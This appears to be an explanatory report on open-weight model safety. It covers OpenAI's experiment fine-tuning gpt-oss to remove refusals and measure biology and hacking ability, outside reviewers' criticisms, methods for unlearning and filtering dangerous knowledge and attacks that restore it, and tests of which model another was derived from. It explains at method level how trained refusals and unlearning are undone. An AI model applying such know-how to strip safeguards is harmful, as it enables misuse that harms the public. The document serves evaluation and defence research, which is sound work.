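In the model card, which reports on the release version, o3 also scores higher on the multiple-choice test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

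The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The specialised version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. The paper implies that some succeeded with hints, but according to the model card, none did. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals could not improve its scores. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

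OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

### What the result rests on

Trained refusals gave gpt-oss almost no protection against this kind of attacker. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and to the browsing tool. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from the pre-training data and roughly halved several sets of biology text, but the halving did not substantially change the model's scores. The argument for releasing the weights was therefore that the model could not do enough harm even with its refusals removed.

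That argument depends on a reliable upper limit on what the model can do, which experiments of this kind can't provide. The researchers trained on fairly small datasets, gave the model simple tools and did no further pre-training. According to the model card, the hacking results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, with better data and methods than anyone had in 2025. A failed attempt does show that the task is hard for a skilled team with limited time, and OpenAI's team was probably more skilled than most attackers.

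OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. The researchers had not retrained the other models, so they may have underestimated how dangerous those models already were, which strengthens the argument. But the comparison also depended on when OpenAI made it. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open-weight rival at first. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

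If every developer reasons like this, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raise the best open-weight score by three points raise it by 30 in total, though each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

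### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and wrote a new test with material that was not available online. It rejected a proposal to drop one of the laboratory tests, saying the test gave information that no other test did.

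METR (2025) accounts for 17 of the 22 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

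This criticism affects OpenAI's main result, that gpt-oss fell below a threshold, because outsiders cannot tell by how much it did so or which scores would have changed the verdict. METR noticed that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests and was still rated below High. The fourth was the test on published laboratory procedures, so the rating may have depended heavily on it. An early version of that test had also overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun all the models.

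The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out attackers with more resources than the one in the paper, and legitimate organisations that might raise the risk unintentionally. METR's example of the latter is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights, which anyone could misuse without paying for the training themselves.

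METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews such publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy and never makes payment depend on the findings.

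According to the same post, OpenAI asked for a review of its method rather than an independent repetition because few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have the equipment and skills to retrain a model on this scale. If so, many smaller developers of open-weight models will also struggle to run such a test before release. The same obstacle would stop most attackers from copying OpenAI's full effort, although removing refusals alone is much easier.

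### Whether to release weights that anyone can retrain

Fine-tuning makes a model imitate its training examples, so the same method can remove a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square or a refusal to help make a biological weapon. A developer who releases weights so that others can correct the model's political bias therefore also lets them remove its safeguards. Some researchers are trying to make models that resist particular kinds of retraining, but neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI could rely on such a method when it released its model.

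Supporters of open weights can cite R1 1776 as a good use of the freedom to retrain a model. Any developer builds its own values and its government's laws into a model, and users elsewhere may reasonably want something different. Users of a hosted model have to persuade the developer to change it or go without, but because DeepSeek had released its weights, Perplexity could retrain the model itself and release the result for others to use.

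Open weights also made it easier to find the fault in Perplexity's work. Rager and colleagues could run the same model at two levels of precision and compare the answers, which users of a hosted service normally can't do. Their method also relies on a feature that most hosted services did not offer. OpenAI's experiment is harder to check, because outsiders would have to retrain gpt-oss themselves or get access to the private versions. OpenAI had good reason to withhold those versions, but as a result readers have to take its estimate on trust more than they would a finding about a public model.

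The main argument against releasing open models is that developers lose control over downloaded copies. For this reason, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, passes on a suggestion that open models should face a stricter evaluation before release than hosted ones. Users can sometimes talk a hosted model out of a refusal too, but OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model such as o3, which it can't do with downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

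If only a few users manage to remove political censorship from a model, the benefit is limited to them and anyone they share it with. But a single user who removes the safeguards from a model that could really help to make a weapon may be enough to cause a disaster. The stronger the model, the more this risk counts against releasing its weights. If a model adds little to what people can already get from a search engine or other free models, losing its refusals does little harm, and the benefits of openness can easily outweigh that harm.

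People who accept all of this can still disagree about a particular release because they disagree about what the model could do after retraining. Someone who trusts OpenAI's estimate has a fairly strong case for releasing gpt-oss, but there is reason to oppose the release if a patient attacker could get much further than OpenAI's team did, or if the undisclosed threshold was too lenient. OpenAI says that other people will "make and implement their own decisions" about keeping the models safe, and it could only try to predict those decisions before it released the weights.

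## Removing knowledge from a model and putting it back: Deep Ignorance and unlearning

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so anyone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model can use all of it. A developer might therefore try to release a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. One way is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training. If the model has already been trained on the material, the developer can delete it from the data and retrain the model from scratch, which researchers call exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning takes much less computation. The developer adjusts the finished model's weights until it stops giving the unwanted answers, but the weights may still contain the knowledge.

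### Deleting one record exactly

Privacy law prompted some of the early work on unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and a model trained on that data may have memorised some of it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard, under which a method counts as unlearning if it produces the same distribution of models as training without the person's record. The standard compares distributions because training on the same data can give different weights each time.

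A developer can't subtract a record from the weights, because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous ones. One record therefore influences every later step, and nobody has a practical way to calculate by how much. Retraining from scratch without the record meets the standard but costs as much as the original training.

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces the amount of retraining needed to remove data. It splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, and the models vote on every answer. Suppose a company has a million customer records in 20 shards of 50,000. If a customer asks for their record to be deleted, the company only has to retrain the one model trained on that record, using the other 49,999 records in its shard, or 5% of the data.

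Slicing the data within each shard saves more work. The company adds the data in stages, say 50 slices, and saves the weights before each new slice. If the record is in the 40th slice, the company goes back to the weights saved just before that slice and repeats the training only from there. But it has to store about 1,000 sets of weights.

The saving shrinks when several requests arrive together, because the records to be removed are usually in different shards. Eight records chosen at random fall in about 6.7 of the 20 shards on average (20 × (1 − 0.95⁸)), so the company has to retrain about a third of its models. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on a set of shopping records, with slicing included. For 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 17 of the 20 shards would need retraining, and the speed-up was only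 1.36 times.

Each model also learns from much less data. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks but by 19.45 points on ImageNet. Starting each model from one already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but the method then can't remove the effect of any of that earlier data.

### Why developers don't train language models in shards

Voting works well when a model chooses a label, such as "cat" or "dog". *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), a comparison of unlearning methods for database software, had to replace SISA's vote with other ways of combining answers for most of its tasks. Twenty language models could pool their scores for each next token, but each would have learned from only a twentieth of the text, and a service would have to run all 20 for every answer. Deletion would still be expensive, at about $3 million for a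 model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or 5% of the estimated $61 million training bill.

Sharding has a more basic problem if the aim is to remove knowledge. A customer's record is in one shard, but a model learns how viruses spread from thousands of documents, which would be in all 20 shards. The developer would have to find all of these documents and retrain every model, so sharding would save no retraining.

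Research on removing dangerous knowledge therefore uses a looser definition of unlearning than privacy research does, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose and examples of what it should keep. The examples don't have to come from the original training data. Unlearning succeeds if the model does badly on the first set, even after someone tries to bring the knowledge back, and still does well on the second.

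### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

The simplest form of approximate unlearning is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. For each token of an unwanted text, the program shifts the weights so that the correct next token gets a lower score. This can easily ruin the whole model, so developers usually train on ordinary text at the same time. If L measures how badly the model predicts a text, the program minimises

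−L(unwanted text) + α × L(ordinary text),

where α sets how strongly it protects the model's other abilities. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the model's internal activations. It pushes them in a random direction when the text is dangerous and holds them steady when it is not.

After either treatment, a model may fail questions on the subject because it no longer has the knowledge or because it has stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to tell which. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts with little connection to one another, so that learning one, such as the World Health Organization's founding in 1948, wouldn't help the model to infer another. If the model improves on the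 facts left out of the retraining, they must still have been in its weights.

They ran the test on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Some were dates of twentieth-century events, and others came from general exam questions and a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. For every unlearning method they tried, including gradient ascent and RMU, the test recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on knowledge from pre-training, when using settings that lowered accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Because the questions were multiple-choice, guessing would have kept the ratio above zero even if all the knowledge had gone, but guessing alone can't explain 88%.

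Deeb and Roger also warn against testing unlearning on invented facts that a model was taught by fine-tuning, as some researchers do. Their results suggest that this shortcut can make a method look more robust than it is for knowledge from pre-training.

### Deep Ignorance: models that never saw the material

If the problem with unlearning is that the knowledge stays in the weights, that knowledge should be harder to teach to a model that never had it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. All the models had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens, but the researchers first filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for some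 of them.

The researchers measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover subjects close to weapons work, such as the genetic modification of viruses, but aren't dangerous themselves. Many are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model scores each answer separately and cannot compare them.

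The filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology, and flagged any document containing two or more of them. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents for the main part of training. The milder version used a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless.

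Matching words is a crude way to filter documents. A classifier set to discard only documents it rated more likely than not to be relevant removed 0.94% of the total. By that measure, the strict filter removed about eight harmless documents for every relevant one. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, because any document the filter missed could teach the model what they were trying to keep out.

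Applying both filtering stages to all the training data took 0.83% as much computation as training a model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour.

| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown together | Biothreat questions, answers scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
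| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then the milder one for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the biothreat questions were set up so that the answers could not be compared, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had almost no useful knowledge of the subject. They did somewhat better when the options were shown together, perhaps because the wording still contained some clues. Filtering hardly changed their general scores.

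The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout the attack, which involved more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Other researchers had generally undone those safeguards within a few hundred steps.

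Circuit breaking, the main alternative to filtering, trains small adapters to scramble a model's activations on dangerous text, but even harmless fine-tuning could undo it. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered their knowledge of the dangerous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for its own business is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

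A determined attacker could go further than O'Brien and colleagues did. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which probably cost less than $200 to rent, and they accept that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP question sets and accompanying papers cost more than $200,000, and real weapons research should be harder to collect than those relatively harmless papers. But they don't know how much of this research an attacker would need.

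### What filtering did not prevent

The filtered models could still use dangerous material that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as one might expect of unfiltered models. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

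O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. That is reasonable for questions that a single abstract answers, but less reassuring for a more capable model, which might combine a hundred papers into a plan the user could not have worked out alone.

For a hosted model, the same property could be an advantage. The developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

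The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to spot clues in the questions.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour, so a developer who filters will still need refusal training. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or comply with a harmful request without knowing anything precise. The *International AI Safety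 Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Removing only part of the material may have little effect, as OpenAI found when it halved some of the biology text in gpt-oss's training data. If a model can learn most facts from the half that remains, a filter has to remove nearly all of the material to make a difference.

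### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before training, but a developer may discover the problem afterwards. Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning last longer. They began with an experiment on two small language models of 100 million weights, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

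When the researchers fine-tuned the bilingual and English-only models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. Testing its answers beforehand would not have revealed this difference. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. It lacked the bilingual model's old weights, where the knowledge of Korean had survived.

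This suggests a practical method: unlearn the knowledge cheaply, then distil the result into a new model. Starting from random weights makes it expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for a set of random numbers, the damaged copy has the weights

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β the size of the random numbers. Distillation then repairs the copy, using the undamaged model as the teacher. A larger α makes the removal last longer but the repair takes more computation.

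At the strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

If the ratio held for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the repair would cost between $37 million and $49 million. Few developers would pay that to remove knowledge of one subject. But many already distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the subject first would add little to their costs.

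The evidence is weaker for realistic cases. Lee and colleagues used the method to remove weapons-related knowledge from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model then relearned that knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text they used for distillation, equal to 0.015% of the original training data. They may be right, but they did not test the method with more text.

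### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make fine-tuning less effective. The training program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on dangerous material, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed the best-known version, TAR, in 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because they considered it expensive and delicate. They cite tests by two other teams, led by Qi and by Che, in which TAR did not hold up well against fine-tuning attacks. TAR also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. A basic difficulty is that the defender cannot rehearse every attack, so an attacker can try different data or training settings.

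A newer approach builds in the resistance during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.03 billion weights. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At the largest size, it took 100,000 tokens for a filtered model and 150,000 for one that had also been through RMU. With suppression during pre-training, it took 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model's predictions on general text hardly changed. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the number used in pre-training, and enough retraining eventually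 overcame every method they tested.

Training on 100,000 tokens overcame the filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's model, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million. These counts can't be compared directly because the studies measured different things and their models differed in size and subject. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve quickly as the model picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts.

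### Larger models and current practice

Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering may work better as models grow. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared two ways of removing medical knowledge. One discarded whole documents, and the other replaced only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder, keeping the rest of each document for training.

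At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size. The token-filtered model also did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little accuracy in biology, but the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

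Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. If this holds for dangerous subjects, a developer's choice of filtering method will affect how well refusal training works later.

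These 2026 experiments used smaller models than Deep Ignorance did, so they show a trend but don't test it at the size of today's leading models. The trend could fail at that size, because larger models tend to learn more from each example and so might learn more from a few documents that slip through a filter. Rathi and Radford found that attackers needed less retraining, as a share of the original training, when the model was bigger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as unresolved whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether dangerous abilities can develop from harmless data.

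Companies have published little about how they filter training data, so it is hard to learn from their practice. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a little more specific. The developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training, and left filters for individual harms to future work.

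### What a developer can settle before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can decide what the model learns and measure how much retraining would restore what was left out. The tests should include fine-tuning on related material, as in Deeb and Roger's test, because nobody can tell from a model's answers alone whether knowledge is missing or hidden. The developer should also test the model with the dangerous material in the prompt. It can then publish how much effort the easiest successful attack took, from which others can learn more than from a quiz score.

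If the developer later finds that the filter missed something, it can train a corrected model, but it cannot correct the copies that other people hold. Nor can it delete those copies if a court orders it to delete the model. Most users want a version that fixes an ordinary fault and will eventually install it, but the few people who want to misuse dangerous knowledge have every reason to keep the old version. Anyone who has already saved the earlier weights doesn't need to retrain the corrected model to recover that knowledge.

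## Establishing which model another was made from: Nemotron, Qwen and provenance tests

A developer may need to know which models were made from its own, either to warn their owners about a fault it has found or to check whether a rival has fine-tuned its weights and sold the result as original work. Many publishers of derived models name the parent model in their documentation, but some leave it out or get it wrong. Researchers have therefore built provenance tests, which look for signs of a common origin in the models themselves.

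### Nemotron's three kinds of parent

NVIDIA publishes a family of language models called Nemotron. According to public documentation, it made some of them from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models and the rest from weights it had trained itself. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used these known parents to try out two provenance tests. Two of the four researchers work for Cisco, which sells network and security products, and two work for VAIL, which identifies models by their behaviour. Each company tested its own tool, so a trial by outsiders would be more convincing.

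Cisco's tool compares models' weights. VAIL's tool runs every model on the same fixed tokens and turns the next-token scores into a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint. Each tool then ranks the other models in its catalogue by similarity to the model being tested. The researchers counted the Qwen models among each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours, meaning the closest 15 of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and the closest 100 of the 1,159 in VAIL's.

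| Documented parent weights | Qwen share of neighbours by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both tools put the three groups in the expected order. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the shares among the models 100,000 times. No shuffle of Cisco's data produced an ordering as strong as the real one, and only one shuffle of VAIL's data did. But several Nemotron models are variants of each other, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

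The tools gave different results for the models NVIDIA trained from its own weights. These models had no more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average when compared by weights, but they had more when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training text, which could make a model behave like Qwen without containing any of its weights. Chang and colleagues think this kind of explanation is possible but can't rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

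The study is also weak evidence about any single model's origin. In Cisco's data, the Qwen share of a model's 15 neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both among models made from Qwen and among those made from NVIDIA's own weights, so a Nemotron model with five Qwen neighbours could belong to either group. In VAIL's data, at least one model made from Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. One reason may be that many of those neighbours are NVIDIA's other Qwen-based models, which count as NVIDIA's.

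The researchers mainly argue that a publisher's country is a poor guide to where a model came from. NVIDIA is American, but some of its models started from Chinese weights. Alibaba doesn't necessarily have access to a copy of Qwen that another company runs. Applying a rule about inherited faults therefore requires evidence of a model's ancestry, and applying a rule about access to data requires evidence of who runs and updates the model.

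### Comparing the weights

An examiner who has both models' weights can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began training from separate random weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next step. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping units 5 and 9, along with all the weights attached to them, doesn't change the model's answers. When two models are trained separately, unit 5 of one therefore has no special connection with unit 5 of the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves the units in place, so unit 5 of a fine-tuned model usually still resembles unit 5 of its parent.

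The test takes the same layer from both models and measures how similar each unit in the first is to each unit in the second. It then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and checks how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are independent, the order of the pairing should be random. With ten units, a random pairing would put every unit in its original place about once in 3.6 million tries (10! = 3,628,800), and a real layer has far more units.

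The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were independent. The test computes one for each layer and combines them. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same layout as Llama 2 7B, and it identified all 69 pairs of related models. For the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 that they list, the p-values were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the lower limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. For four unrelated models, they were between 0.16 and 0.88. The test also recognised Llemma as a derivative, although its makers had trained it on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training.

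A similarity score means little without a baseline. Earlier researchers found the plain distance between two models' weights unreliable because some derivatives were further from their parent than unrelated models were from it. Zhu and colleagues got dependable results from the same measure by recalculating it many times with the units shuffled and checking whether the real distance was unusually small by comparison. Anyone who alleges copying because two models' weights are "98% similar" should therefore also report the figure for models known to be unrelated.

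A copier can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't affect the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. In many language models, two matrices feed each hidden unit, and shuffling one without shuffling the other in the same way stops the model from working properly. The second test pairs up the units twice, once with each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Unlike the basic test, it doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated pairs. It still worked after the researchers replaced and retrained the hidden units in one layer, which they tried separately for each of 32 layers.

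The second test can also find copied parts. Meta had said that it made two small Llama 3.2 models by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test showed which layers Meta had probably kept. The basic test showed that StripedHyena-Nous-7B probably shares some components with Mistral 7B, although the two models have different designs. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

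Cisco's tool combines five comparisons of two models' weights, including a comparison of the numbers that represent each token. It ignores the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because many unrelated models share one. In Cisco's own trial on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, the tool misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width.

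Distillation also shows why a test needs a clear definition of descent. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because it started from its own random weights, while Cisco counts formal distillation as descent. The two could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same student model, each correct under its own definition.

### Comparing the answers

Outsiders can't compare weights if the suspect is a hosted model, but they can still send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) shows how to use the answers. The tester writes random short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it with "be". The tester gives each prompt to the suspect and to the claimed parent and counts how often the first token of their answers matches.

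Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester repeats the comparison with several control models that cannot be the suspect's parent. The claimed parent must agree with the suspect significantly more often than any control does.

Suppose a suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 550. The average of the two rates is p = 0.585, and a standard test for the difference between two proportions gives

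z = (0.620 − 0.550) / √(2 × 0.585 × 0.415 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2.

A difference this large would arise by chance about seven times in 10,000 if the true rates were equal. With 250 prompts and the same percentages, z would be 1.6 and the probability about 6%, which is usually too high to count as evidence.

Comparing a model with more controls also raises the chance of a fluke, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. In the example, the largest p-value, from the closest control, is 0.0007. That is below even the strictest threshold of 0.005, so all ten comparisons pass.

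Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights each. When the test had to pick the parent from all the candidates, using 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it picked were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the derivatives (recall). When the tester named a single suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

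Using more prompts identified more derivatives but also produced more false positives. On the larger of two sets of models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test can detect smaller differences in agreement, some of which are unrelated to descent.

The choice of controls matters even more. When the researchers used only four controls, chosen at random from a varied set, precision fell below 10%. A medical model will agree with another medical model more often than with a general chatbot, so a tester who uses only general chatbots as controls may mistake a shared subject for shared ancestry. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test whether a copier could evade the method by altering the model's answers.

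### When unrelated models agree more than relatives

Even good controls may not help if two developers trained their models on similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed this with Pythia, EleutherAI's set of research models trained on a text collection called the Pile. EleutherAI separately trained two versions with 1.4 billion weights, one on the full collection and the other on a copy without duplicates. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while a model fine-tuned from the first version agreed with it on only 77.1%.

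Nikolić and colleagues' test would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The closest of their usual controls agreed with the first Pythia model on only 64.5% of prompts, so the pair's 79.8% agreement stood out. The small p-value correctly rules out chance but doesn't show whether descent or shared data is responsible. Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the Pile, which was probably in all the models' training data, and this may have made the agreement unusually high.

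Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they compared models' scores for the next token. Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. Comparing outputs is therefore better for raising suspicion than for proving that one model was made from another, especially when the developer may have used the same public text.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) try to reduce this problem by using multiple-choice questions that the claimed parent reliably gets wrong, and discarding those where unrelated models often choose the same wrong answer. Scholars trace manuscripts in a similar way, since two copies with the same odd mistake probably have a common source.

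In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model derived from Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as its parent to 32 of 40 random questions, and a smaller, unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the derived model matched the parent 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated ones. Selecting the questions requires access to the parent's next-token scores, but the suspect model only has to answer them. Zhang and colleagues did not test providers that recognise the test questions and change their answers.

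### Traces of the order of training

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids the problem of shared data by checking for traces of the order in which the parent was trained on its data. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the parent's developer shuffled the data, the order is random, and a model trained separately should not reflect it, even if it was trained on exactly the same documents.

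The tester needs a record of the order in which the parent model was trained on its texts. They take a random sample of these texts, score each by the probability the suspect model assigns to it, and check whether later texts tend to score higher. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the tester first subtracts an unrelated model's score for the same text. The p-value is exact, so the tester can set the chance of accusing an innocent developer in advance.

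The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error from zero and could easily be chance. With a million texts, the same correlation is about ten standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose training order is public. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting the original training text, which suggests that a copier may have to damage the model to hide its origin. The researchers estimated that a test would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can estimate them from its answers.

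A variant of the test needs only published text, such as the posts of a social media account. The simpler form needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another form needs only a few hundred, but the developer must repeat the last part of the parent model's training several times with the data in a different order. In a trial with 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but the results varied widely.

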